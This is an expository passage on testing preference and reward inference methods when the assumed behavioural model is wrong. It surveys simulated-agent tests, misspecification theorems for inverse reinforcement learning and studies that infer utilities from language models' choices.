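Trad and Sanchez describe the result of an inverse crime as an "upper quality limit" for the method. In preference inference, this limit applies only to agents about as noisy as the simulated ones. If real people choose more consistently, the method may measure their preferences more precisely than it did in the simulation.

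### From Weights to Words

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) ran the same procedure on simulated and real people to predict choices between options that differ in many ways, such as films. A language model first suggests reasons for choosing each option. The program groups these reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour, and then estimates how much weight a person puts on each one, using the Boltzmann rule for choices between two options.

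Participants made 20 choices each, about 450 of them between responses to moral dilemmas and about 450 others between films. Some participants only made choices. Others also saw what the program inferred from each choice, for example that they love action films. One group could affirm or remove each inference, and another could change it to any of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love".

The simulated participants mostly follow the model used for inference. Each cares about two or three of the ten dimensions, is indifferent to the others, and chooses by the Boltzmann rule. If asked for feedback, a participant reports its true preferences, with a 10% chance of error on each dimension. The simulation differs from the method in that the method's prior does not assume people care about only a few dimensions.

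Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how often the method correctly predicted choices left out of the fitting. The table shows the gains in percentage points, with the same program settings for simulated and real participants:

| Change to the method | Simulated | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas: named dimensions instead of random ones | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Films: named dimensions instead of random ones | 9.6 | 4.6 |
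| Dilemmas: adding feedback to affirm or remove | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Dilemmas: adding feedback on five levels | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| Films: adding feedback to affirm or remove | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Films: adding feedback on five levels | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The simulation correctly predicted that named dimensions would help, but it overestimated the benefit of feedback in all four cases. In people, only the gain from affirming or removing inferences about dilemmas was statistically significant. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that real people may systematically overstate or understate some preferences, while simulated people make only random errors. For dilemmas, the simulation also predicted a larger gain from the five-level scale, but in people the simpler feedback improved predictions slightly more, a difference that could be due to chance.

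The program settings were also part of the problem. When the researchers chose the settings by testing them on other participants, the gains from feedback on dilemmas rose to 4.5 points for affirming or removing and 2.3 points for the five-level scale. For films, the gain from the five-level scale rose to 2.6 points, but affirming or removing still did not help.

The simulation is good evidence that the program works from start to finish and that feedback could in principle add information to 20 choices. It is weaker evidence about how much feedback helps real people, because it assumes that they report their preferences accurately. It also provides no direct evidence that the method recovers the weights. The researchers knew each simulated participant's true weights but reported only how often the method predicted choices correctly (56% to 65% of the time with named dimensions). Their conclusion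 that choices "recover individual preferences from a handful of trials" therefore goes further than their tests. To support it, they could have compared the true and recovered weights in the simulation, then checked whether the weights inferred from people predict other kinds of behaviour.

Asking the participants does not settle the matter either. People shown two summaries of their preferences preferred the one that used their feedback, even when they gave feedback about films through the affirm-or-remove option, which did not improve predictions. They may have preferred it because they recognised their own corrections.

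### Does good prediction close the gap?

Researchers often support an inferred utility by showing that it predicts real choices they did not use for fitting. This guards against *overfitting*, in which a model matches chance features of the data. But the undiscounted model above would also pass this check, since it correctly predicts that the agent will choose the later reward 38% of the time.

A model can even predict the choices of an agent that follows a different rule better than those of an agent that follows the model's own rule. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* gives an example in which an agent sees one of three pictures and has to learn which of three buttons gives a reward. The model learns a separate value for each button with each picture. The first agent follows this model but chooses noisily, so its choices are hard to predict. The second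 agent ignores the pictures and learns one value per button, but chooses more consistently. The model assigns higher probability to the second agent's choices than to the first agent's.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether utilities that predict a language model's choices also predict how hard it works. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and adopting government policies. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, separately for each model and area. These 28 sets of utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. Within a group, the utilities also nearly always rose with the number of lives saved, as consistent utilities should.

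The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate passages from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without knowing about the promised outcomes.

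Zhou and Ackerman also tested other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect it. Leaving out ties, the results were:

| First prompt | Second prompt | First entry wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea to make a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
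| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

High-utility outcomes produced no significant improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The plea for effort produced a significant improvement in 25 of them. The models did no better with a high-utility outcome than with the ordinary prompt from the effort experiment, so they still had room to improve. Allowing them to reason before writing essays did not change the result.

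Larger differences in utility did not reliably increase the win rate. The win rate was highest, at 57.3%, in the tenth of comparisons with the largest differences, but it did not rise steadily across the other nine tenths. Zhou and Ackerman sampled from the top and bottom thirds to avoid relying on a few extreme outcomes, and they acknowledge that even higher utilities might have an effect. An experiment with only the most extreme pairs could test this.

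The study shows that a utility can predict one kind of behaviour very well and another hardly at all, but it does not show why. The models may not want the outcomes they choose, may not believe the sponsor's promise, or may not connect the quality of their writing with the chance of winning. Their response to harmful outcomes shows that they do not simply ignore the promise, but that response could come from safety training rather than a general tendency to work for what they want.

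Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the choices do not reveal desires that motivate the models. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that these utilities do not predict the quality of these models' writing. The researchers did not test the latest frontier models. They also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

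A matched recovery test would not have predicted this result. The researchers fitted each set of utilities to thousands of choices, so the method would probably have easily recovered the utilities of a simulated agent that chose by the same rule. But that agent can only choose between outcomes, and the simulation has no rule for how utility affects effort, so it cannot test whether such a link exists.

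### Predictive checks and new settings

In a *predictive check*, the researcher simulates agents with the fitted parameters, analyses their behaviour in the same way as the real data, and compares the two to find patterns in the real behaviour that the fitted model cannot reproduce. This check reveals the wrong model in the task with three pictures. When researchers fit the model that learns from pictures to the behaviour of the agent that ignores them, and then simulate the fitted model, it learns to choose the correct button more often than the agent did.

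The fitted model has to make its own choices in this check. If it only predicts each next choice from the person's real history, its predictions can reflect patterns in that history that the model could never produce itself. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* describes an example by Palminteri and colleagues, in which a good option becomes bad partway through a task. The simulated subject learns from rewards and eventually switches. A model of pure habit predicts the subject's next choices fairly well, because the subject usually repeats itself before and after the switch. By standard measures, the habit model even fits better than a model that responds to the last reward. But when the habit model makes its own choices, it does not respond to the change, because rewards have no effect on it.

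A predictive check can find only errors that affect the recorded behaviour. In the discounting example, both the agent and the fitted model choose the later reward 38% of the time, so the check passes. Suppose instead that the later reward arrives after one step in half of the 10,000 choices and after two steps in the other half. The agent chooses it 50% of the time after one step and 38% after two. The undiscounted model can predict only one share for both delays, so its best fit is 44%, which gives an estimated reward value of 0.75. Each observed share has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so errors of 6 points clearly show that something is wrong.

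A researcher who then added a discount to the model would recover both the true value of 2 and the true discount of 0.5. But the new model has two free parameters and is fitted to only two shares, so its perfect fit is no evidence that discounting works as the model assumes. The researcher would need data from a third delay to test that.

Testing in a new setting goes a step further. The researcher fits the model in one setting, writes down its predictions for another, and only then observes the agent there. If the undiscounted model is fitted only to choices with a two-step delay, its predictions for other delays are:

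| Delay of the larger reward | Agent chooses it | Model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 38% |
| 1 step | 50% | 38% |
| 2 steps | 38% | 38% |
| 4 steps | 29% | 38% |

The new setting should change whatever the researcher is unsure about. New participants or different prompt rewards would not reveal the missing discount if the delay stayed at two steps. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment was a test of this kind because it switched the models from choosing outcomes to working for them.

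Success in a new setting is stronger evidence than success on held-out choices, but it does not prove that the inferred utility is correct. An agent with the opposite utility that chose as badly as possible would make the same choices in every setting. Failure is also hard to interpret when the agent is real. If the predictions for a new delay are wrong, the agent may discount future rewards, or it may distrust the experimenter's promise to pay later. Both make delayed rewards less attractive, and the researcher has no record of the agent's true utility to help tell them apart.

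## Testing with agents that differ from the assumed model

A mismatched test uses a simulated agent, so the tester knows exactly how the agent departs from the assumed behavioural model. Any error beyond that of the matched test therefore comes from that departure.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The tester first runs the matched test as a baseline. The next step is to keep the same true utilities, task and amount of data, change one assumption about the generating agent, and run the unchanged method again. It should be possible to increase the change in steps from zero:

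| Assumption | How the agent departs from it | What the tester increases |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | It sometimes chooses at random | The share of random choices |
| Planning depth | It ignores rewards beyond a few steps | The number of steps it ignores |
| Discounting | It discounts more steeply than the method assumes | The gap between the two discount factors |
| Beliefs | It misjudges how likely its actions are to succeed | The gap between believed and true probabilities |
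| Knowledge | It is still learning the task | The share of the record that comes from early attempts |
| Options | It overlooks some of them | The share it overlooks |
| Information | It sees something the record leaves out | How often the missing fact changes its choice |

For example, suppose the canteen sometimes serves a roast. Compared with a sandwich, the woman values the hot meal at 0.5 and the roast at 2. On some days she chooses between a sandwich and the hot meal, and on others between a sandwich and the roast. She follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 2, except on days when she is distracted and picks at random. The method knows β but assumes that she is never distracted. With unlimited data, it returns these values:

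| Days distracted | Hot meal (true value 0.5) | Roast (true value 2) | Raffle ticket (true value 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 2% | 0.49 | 1.78 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 1.32 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.39 | 1.02 | 0.31 |

The raffle ticket gives a 30% chance of a roast and otherwise a sandwich, so it is worth 0.3 times as much as the roast. The woman prefers the ticket to a hot meal. The method infers this preference correctly if she is distracted on fewer than about 5% of days, but otherwise it ranks the hot meal higher.

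Distraction affects the estimate for the roast most because the diner almost never turns a roast down when she is paying attention. If she is distracted on 10% of days, she takes the sandwich instead of the roast 6.6% of the time, and 5 of those 6.6 percentage points come from distraction. The method treats all 6.6 points as evidence that she doesn't like roasts very much.

The tester should run the test with exact choice probabilities, as here, and then with a realistic amount of data. With 100 choices of each kind, the standard error for the roast is about 0.38. This is larger than the error of 0.22 caused by 2% distraction, so the tester would need to average over many simulated diners to detect that error.

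Because the departures have different units, the tester should also record how much each one changes the agent's choices. For example, 10% distraction lowers the probability of choosing the roast by 4.8 percentage points. The tester can then compare the resulting error with the error from a false belief that changes behaviour by the same amount. Testing a few combinations also helps, because the errors from two departures can add up or cancel.

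### A table of agents and models

If several behavioural models are plausible, the tester can generate data from each one and fit all of them to every dataset. Hato, Schumacher and colleagues did this for two models of quick decisions in *Lévy Versus Wiener* (2025). Those models describe response times, but the design would be the same for preferences.

In the standard diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, which triggers the response. The noise follows a normal distribution. The Lévy-flight model allows occasional large jumps in the evidence, and a parameter α controls how common they are. At α = 2 there are no jumps, so the two models are identical. The researchers varied α between 1 and 2.

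They simulated 1,000 participants from each model, with 500 decisions each, and measured recovery by R². A value of 1 means perfect recovery, 0 means the estimates are no better than guessing the average for everyone, and a negative value means they are worse. For the basic versions of the models, the results were:

| Model that generated the data | Model fitted | Speed of evidence (two stimuli) | Distance between boundaries | Starting point | Time not spent deciding |
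|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Diffusion | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Lévy | Lévy | 0.94, 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Diffusion | Lévy | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lévy | Diffusion | 0.74, 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Only the last row shows a serious loss of accuracy. The Lévy model includes the diffusion model as a special case, so it can fit data from either. The diffusion model has no jumps, so it fits the quick responses they cause by underestimating the time not spent deciding. It also overestimates the distance between the boundaries. Both errors grew as α fell.

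A researcher using the method would have had no warning of these errors. Posterior contraction, which measures how much the data narrowed the range of plausible values, was between 0.95 and 1.00 in the last row, about the same as in the matched tests, so the wrong estimates would have looked just as certain.

Hato and colleagues also tested fuller versions of the models, in which some parameters vary from one decision to the next. The extra parameters absorbed part of the error. Fitting the full diffusion model to jumpy data gave an R² of 0.94 for the time not spent deciding, up from 0.85 with the basic model. But R² for how much this time varies was only 0.29, compared with 0.80 with the full Lévy model on the same data. A flexible noise model might protect estimates of utility in the same way, but researchers should then be wary of interpreting the noise parameters.

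The researchers then fitted both models to data from 43 people who judged whether an image was mostly dark or mostly light. The average α was 1.47 when people had to be fast and 1.85 when they had to be accurate. In both models, the estimated boundaries were further apart when accuracy mattered, by 0.70 in the basic diffusion model and 0.85 in the basic Lévy model. Using the wrong model would therefore have changed the estimated size of this effect but not its direction.

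It is uncertain whether real decisions involve such jumps. *Are there jumps in evidence accumulation* points out that irregular noise in individual neurons can average out to a nearly normal distribution, so the standard model may describe observable behaviour well enough, except perhaps when people are new to a task.

### Agents that are still learning

Most methods assume that the agent already knows the task. Giles and Chan tested this assumption in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020), using a five-by-five grid with a hole and two reward squares. Each reward had one of five values, so there were 25 possible reward functions, which the method initially treated as equally likely. The agent's moves sometimes went in the wrong direction.

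The expert agent knew the grid and followed the Boltzmann rule with β = 2, while the learner started by valuing every action at zero and updated these values after each attempt. The researchers ran the inference 150 times with each kind of agent mistaken for the other. After 181 attempts, treating the learner as an expert gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%, and treating the expert as a learner did no better.

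This score gives no credit to a method that gets one of the two rewards slightly wrong. The result shows that the method failed to identify the exact reward function, but not how badly an assistant using its answer would have performed.

When the method treated the learner as an expert, it inferred preferences least accurately from the earliest attempts and more accurately as the learner approached expert behaviour. Giles and Chan conclude that researchers are right to let people practise before recording them.

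Assuming the wrong details of how the agent learns was usually less harmful than ignoring learning altogether. The researchers varied a parameter λ, which determines how much the learner relies on the rewards it received later in an attempt rather than its own estimates of what would follow. When the learner's λ was 0.5, methods that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%. Only the most extreme mismatches were about as harmful as ignoring learning.

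A learner can reveal preferences that an expert can't. Suppose two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. Someone still learning the odds who presses the left button and gets an apple will tend to press it again if they prefer apples, and switch if they prefer bananas.

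The researchers confirmed this in a task with four possible reward functions that differed only by potential shaping. The expert behaved the same way under all four, so the method could not use its behaviour to tell them apart. When the agent was a learner with β = 5, the probability that the method assigned to the true reward function approached 1 within 500 attempts. However, the method was given the learning rule, which a researcher studying real people would have to guess.

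### Options the agent did not consider

A choice is informative only in relation to the alternatives. Suppose a diner who dislikes spicy food arrives late, when only curries with a heat of 2 and 3 are left, and takes the milder one. If the method assumes that the options were 0, 1 and 2, it will infer that she likes her food as hot as possible. If it assumes that they were 0, 1, 2 and 3, it will still wrongly infer that she prefers hotter food, but the best-fitting weight on heat is only 0.42 with β = 1, because the options now include the hotter curry she rejected.

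In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied such errors on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, and a simulated robot inferred how much the person minded lava and each extra step. The robot used the Boltzmann rule but was wrong about which routes the person could have chosen.

The researchers measured regret against a robot that knew the person's real options, so it could be negative if the mistake happened to help. The reward for reaching the goal was 2. There were 24 trials of each kind:

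| Was the best route open to the person? | Error in the robot's list of routes | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | 0.00 |
| No | Adds some | 0.23 |
| No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.06 |

When the best route across the real and assumed lists was open to the person, errors in the assumed list did little harm on average. Assumed lists that only left out routes and those that only added them gave results that were exact mirror images. If the person would choose the same route from either list, swapping the real and assumed lists reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that regret therefore averages zero if each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse.

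The worst results occurred when the best route was closed to the person and the robot's list also left out routes that the person had rejected. As with the diner, the chosen route could then be the worst on the robot's list, leading the robot to infer the opposite of the truth. The average regret of 2.06 is imprecise, however, because one trial with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of it. The median regret was zero for every kind of error.

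The researchers suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. In a fifth grid, they simulated a person who considered only routes that end at the goal, and who therefore demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered one particular route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This single mistake led to a regret of 0.67.

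### Information missing from the record

The agent may also know something the researcher does not. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, but the dataset does not record blood pressure. A researcher using a standard method will conclude that B is better and that doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time.

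A tester can easily increase this departure in steps. If the method uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, it infers that B is better by 2.94 when 5% of patients need A, by 1.10 when 25% do, and by 0 when half do. In the last case, the doctors appear not to care which treatment they give, although they always choose the right one.

Benac and colleagues developed a way to estimate how much information would have to be missing from a real dataset. Their method first infers a single reward function from the recorded data. It then keeps that function fixed and allows a separate adjustment, zₙ, for each patient's course of treatment. It looks for the smallest adjustments that make the doctors' decisions look close to optimal:

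minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖, subject to a total mismatch between actual and optimal decisions of at most ζ

The tester chooses the tolerance ζ. The researchers also had to fix how the adjustments enter the reward, because otherwise the method could make the adjustments arbitrarily small and compensate by multiplying them by a large number elsewhere in the formula.

The method was tested on simulated navigation tasks and a simulator of cancer treatment before being applied to intensive care data. The adjustments grew in proportion to the amount of information hidden, and hiding unimportant features had little effect on them. The adjustments also separated cases according to the hidden facts behind the decisions. However, the method assumes that the doctors are close to optimal, so if some make mistakes, it will attribute those mistakes to missing information.

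### Which departures a model can tolerate

These experiments cover only the agents that the researchers simulated. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have tried to describe every departure that a behavioural model can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a method with unlimited data. Let f be the behavioural model it assumes and g the model the agent actually follows. Both turn a reward function into a policy. An agent with the reward R* therefore behaves according to g(R*), and the method looks for a reward R that explains this behaviour under its own model:

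f(R) = g(R*)

The assumed model f is *robust* to g if every R that satisfies this equation is close enough to R*. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g can, and that the method infers an R close enough to R* when the agent follows f.

"Close enough" can mean that the two rewards have the same best policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The tolerated departures are:

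| Assumed model | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best action most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description known | A wrong weight on varied behaviour only |

A method that assumes optimal behaviour treats every action as a best action, so it cannot account for mistakes. The Boltzmann model allows for them by assuming that an agent sometimes chooses worse actions but is more likely to choose better ones. If a distracted woman in a canteen still chooses her favourite meal most often, a method that uses this model correctly identifies it as her favourite.

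But ranking all policies includes ranking mixtures, such as having the roast on 30% of days and a sandwich on the rest. This mixture has the same expected value as the raffle ticket, which the method ranked wrongly when she was distracted too often. If the method's only error had been assuming the wrong β, say 1 instead of 2, it would have valued the hot meal at 1 and the ticket at 1.2, and so ranked them correctly.

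The maximum-entropy agent, called entropy-regularised earlier, gets a bonus for varying its actions. It can prefer an action that leads to many later choices, even if another action would earn more reward. A method that assumes the Boltzmann model may then mistake the agent's most frequent action for the best one.

A test that requires two rewards to rank policies identically treats small and large errors alike. Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measure the error with a STARC distance in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. On their scale, 1 means that two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, and 0.5 means they are roughly unrelated. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had used the ordinary distance between rewards, which can be tiny even when the rankings are opposite.

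For the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, the 2024 paper proves that the error never exceeds a limit ε if and only if the agent behaves as the assumed model would with a reward within ε of the true one. A tester can therefore assess a departure from the Boltzmann model by asking, for each true reward, which reward would make a Boltzmann agent behave the same way and how far that reward is from the true one.

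The paper also proves that an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. Suppose the woman values the hot meal 0.001 more than the sandwich. With β = 2, she chooses it 50.05% of the time, and a drop of 0.1 percentage points would reverse the inferred preference. Excluding small rewards does not help, because lunches worth 100.001 and 100 produce the same choices. A tester can avoid this problem by simulating agents whose preferences noticeably affect their behaviour.

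### Why small errors can matter greatly

According to the 2024 paper, a method that makes even slightly wrong assumptions about the discount factor or the effects of actions can have a STARC error of about 0.5. For the discount factor, this requires only that actions affect what happens. Both results apply to all three models in the table.

To see how this can happen, return to the earlier choice between a shortcut with a reward of 7 and a longer route through a halfway stop, and suppose that a traveller faces it. The table shows what the longer route is worth under two reward functions:

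| Rewards for the two steps | Value with a discount factor of 0.95 | Value with a discount factor of 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 10 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| −285, then 310 | 9.5 | 6.4 |

The two reward functions differ only by potential shaping with a discount factor of 0.95, so a method that assumes 0.95 predicts the same behaviour for both. Suppose the traveller's true reward is the second one and the true discount factor is 0.94. The traveller takes the shortcut, because 6.4 is less than 7. The method predicts that a traveller with this reward will take the longer route, so it rules out the true reward.

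Under the first reward function, the same error would hardly matter. It is harmful only when a large loss now leads to a gain of nearly the same size later. That might be true of years of study for a better-paid career, but not of a choice between two lunches.

An agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions raise a similar problem. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that believes it is on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it expects to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose its reward is −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each of the two diagonals. It expects an average reward of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, so it tries to go right.

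If the grid is not slippery and the method assumes that the agent knows this, the method will infer that the agent likes moving straight right, even though the agent gets −1 every time it does so. If moves to the left have the opposite rewards, the agent would be better off going left.

These theorems are about the worst case, so a model counts as not robust if the method infers one reward badly, even if it does well on most others. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and note that restricting the possible rewards may remove the bad cases, provided the true reward is still allowed.

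In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate show that the problem can arise with any policy, because the rewards that explain a policy under one discount factor always include some that rank policies in nearly opposite orders under another. The size of the error therefore depends on which of these rewards the method picks. A prior that favours small rewards would make extreme answers less likely, but it would also make the correct answer less likely for a traveller who really does face a cost of 285 and a gain of 310.

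A mismatched test can measure the errors in more typical cases. The tester draws realistic utilities, gives the agents a discount factor of 0.94, runs a method that assumes 0.95, and reports the distribution of errors. Given the theorems, it makes sense to include some agents that face large losses followed by large gains, since a test without them would probably make the method look safer than it is.

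Making the behavioural model more accurate seems to help in practice. Skalse and Abate report that Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021), in experiments using models from psychology, confirmed that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors and found that making the model more accurate reduced them. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the behavioural model from data before inferring the reward, but concluded that this has significant practical difficulties.

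### When a wrong horizon helps

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They found that a method with little data often does better if it assumes the agent plans less far ahead than it does.

Their explanation is overfitting. A method that considers long-term plans can explain a few observations in many ways, and may pick one that fits by chance. Assuming a shorter horizon leaves fewer possibilities. The researchers prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from using the inferred reward and horizon is at most

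[2r_max / (1 − γ)²] · √(log(|S| · |Π_γ| / 2δ) / 2N) + r_max · (γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)]

Here γ₀ is the agent's true discount factor, γ is the one the method uses, and r_max is the largest possible reward. N is the number of observed choices, |S| is the number of states, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal with discount factor γ.

The term before the plus sign is the error from limited data. Raising γ from 0.90 to 0.95 quadruples its leading fraction, from 200r_max to 800r_max, and the researchers prove that |Π_γ| also grows. The term after the plus sign is the loss from planning with the wrong horizon. If γ₀ is 0.95, this loss falls from 10r_max to zero as γ rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The best horizon may therefore lie between a very short one and the true one.

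The formula gives a bound that is too loose to identify that choice. On a grid of 25 squares with γ = γ₀ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 20r_max, the largest possible loss, only after more than 4,400 observations, even if there is only one possible policy. Also, a bound that falls and then rises does not prove that the actual loss does the same.

The argument also requires some restriction on the possible rewards. If each action in each state could have any reward, then any policy could be optimal even for an agent that cared only about the next step, so shortening the horizon would not rule out any policy.

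Experiments by Xu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They modified two standard methods to choose the discount factor by *cross-validation*, which means fitting the reward to part of the data with several discount factors and keeping the one that best predicts the rest. They report that the results on four tasks supported their analysis.

Skalse and Abate's conclusion and that of Xu and colleagues can both be true because they address different questions. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data and ask whether the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly. Xu and colleagues work with limited data and ask how well an agent performs when it plans with both the inferred reward and the shortened horizon. In that setting, an error in the reward can compensate for the error in the horizon, so the agent may perform well even if the same reward would be misleading with a different horizon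 or in a different environment.

When assuming a short horizon improves results, the reason may be that it reduces overfitting. A tester can check this by varying the assumed horizon and the amount of data together, and scoring the inferred reward separately from the policy. If overfitting is the reason, the benefit should disappear as the amount of data grows. A researcher who wants to know what the agent values should not choose the horizon by the policy's performance alone.

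### Who chooses the departures?

One objection to these tests is that testers choose both the model and the ways in which agents depart from it. They may think only of distraction and discounting, while real people differ from the model in ways that nobody has described. A method that passes many such tests may still fail when people depart from the model in a way that was not tested.

One response is to report how far an agent must depart from the assumed model before the conclusion changes. In the canteen example, the method ranks the ticket and the hot meal correctly unless the woman is distracted on more than about 5% of days. A researcher can compare this figure with evidence about real people, for example by checking how often they choose an option that is worse in every respect. The α values that Hato and colleagues estimated from real participants and the adjustments that Benac and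 colleagues calculated from medical records serve a similar purpose.

This still covers only the departures that the tester thought of. A worst-case search is broader because the tester limits how much the agent's choice probabilities can change, for any reason, and looks for the most harmful change within that limit. In the canteen, the worst change makes the woman choose the hot meal more often and the roast less often. A shift of 1.1 percentage points in each probability is enough to reverse the ranking of the ticket and the hot meal, whereas distraction has to lower the probability of choosing the roast by about 2.3 points.

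The limit of 1.1 points applies to any departure, whether it comes from habit, false beliefs or something unknown. But researchers cannot measure how far a real person's choices are from those the model would predict given the person's true utility. As the discounting example showed, a good fit does not mean the difference is small. The search can also overstate the likely error, because the most harmful change may not resemble anything a person would do.

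Another response is to have one group choose the utilities and write the agents, and a second group infer the utilities without knowing how the agents work. Similarly, the geophysicists in the previous section tested their program on echoes that another group had simulated. This prevents testers from choosing, even unintentionally, the departures that their method handles well. However, both groups may have learned the same models from the same textbooks. Trained agents such as language models avoid this problem because nobody writes their choice rule, but the tester can't be certain of their true utility.

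## Testing on language models with an instilled utility

A tester can give a language model a utility by training it on a known reward or by describing in a prompt what it should value. The tester gives the inference method only the model's behaviour and compares the utility it infers with this *instilled utility*. The agent generating the behaviour is no longer a copy of the inference model, but training can fail and models do not always follow instructions.

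### Intended, expressed and inferred utility

The tester now has three utilities to compare. The *intended* utility is the one the tester tried to instil. The *expressed* utility is the one that best describes the model's choices. The *inferred* utility is the one the method returns.

Suppose a tester trains a model to choose between flats and wants it to give quiet a weight of 2. The comparison can come out in several ways:

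| Intended | Expressed | Inferred | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Training and inference both worked |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Training failed, and the method correctly reported the result |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Inference failed |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | Training failed, and the method got its answer from something other than the model's choices |

A tester who compares only the intended and inferred weights cannot tell the second case from the third and would count the fourth as a success.

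To separate these cases, the tester needs a measure of the expressed utility that is independent of the method under test. For example, the tester could offer the model pairs of flats that are identical except that one is quieter. With β = 1, a model with a weight of 2 chooses the quieter flat 88% of the time, and a model with a weight of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. This check still assumes the Boltzmann rule, but it needs no prior and no assumptions about other attributes. If the tester trained the model on a known reward, they can check even more simply whether the model's behaviour earns more of that reward than before training.

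Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, measured the expressed weights in a similar way. They trained GPT-4o models to choose between options according to randomly drawn weights on the options' attributes. They then estimated each model's learned weights by fitting a logistic regression to its choices, which amounts to the Boltzmann rule for two options, and asked the model to report its weights. The reported and estimated weights correlated at about 0.5. Comparing the reports with the intended weights instead would have made any failure of the training look like a failure of self-knowledge.

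Another advantage of random weights is that they can't be guessed from common sense, so a method has to infer them from the model's choices. Several other studies have tried to recover a dislike of insults and threats, which could be guessed.

### Recovering a toxicity reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used two small language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The true reward was a *reward model*, a program that scores text, which gave higher scores to less toxic text. The researchers trained each Pythia model to write text that scored well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This is the usual procedure in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward model stands in for human judges.

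The inference method looks for a reward that scores the trained model's non-toxic text above the original model's toxic text. The original Pythia model represents each text as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The recovered reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the method has to learn only the weights.

The design worked in a small demonstration. A Pythia model completed sentences of the form "The … is …" with an adjective. Before training on the reward, 151 of its 500 adjectives were on a list of toxic words. Afterwards none were, so the training had succeeded. The recovered reward had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.40 with the true one. A method that separated toxic from non-toxic words perfectly would average a correlation of only about 0.5, because the true reward was about 0.5 for non-toxic words and −0.5 for toxic ones, plus random noise that no method could predict.

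In the main experiment, the researchers tested the recovered rewards on 500 online comments from the Jigsaw dataset, half of them labelled toxic. The abstract reports accuracy of up to 85%. The error rates in the appendix imply 75% for the smaller model and 85% for the larger one, while the main text gives 84% and 89%.

These figures compare the recovered reward with the labels, but a recovery test should compare it with the true reward. The larger model's recovered reward matched the true reward model's toxic or non-toxic classification in only 72% of cases. Classifying every comment as non-toxic would have matched it in 64%. In about half of the disagreements, the labels matched the recovered reward rather than the true reward model. Joselowitz and colleagues treat this as a strength, and it might be one in a toxicity filter, but a recovery test should count these disagreements as errors.

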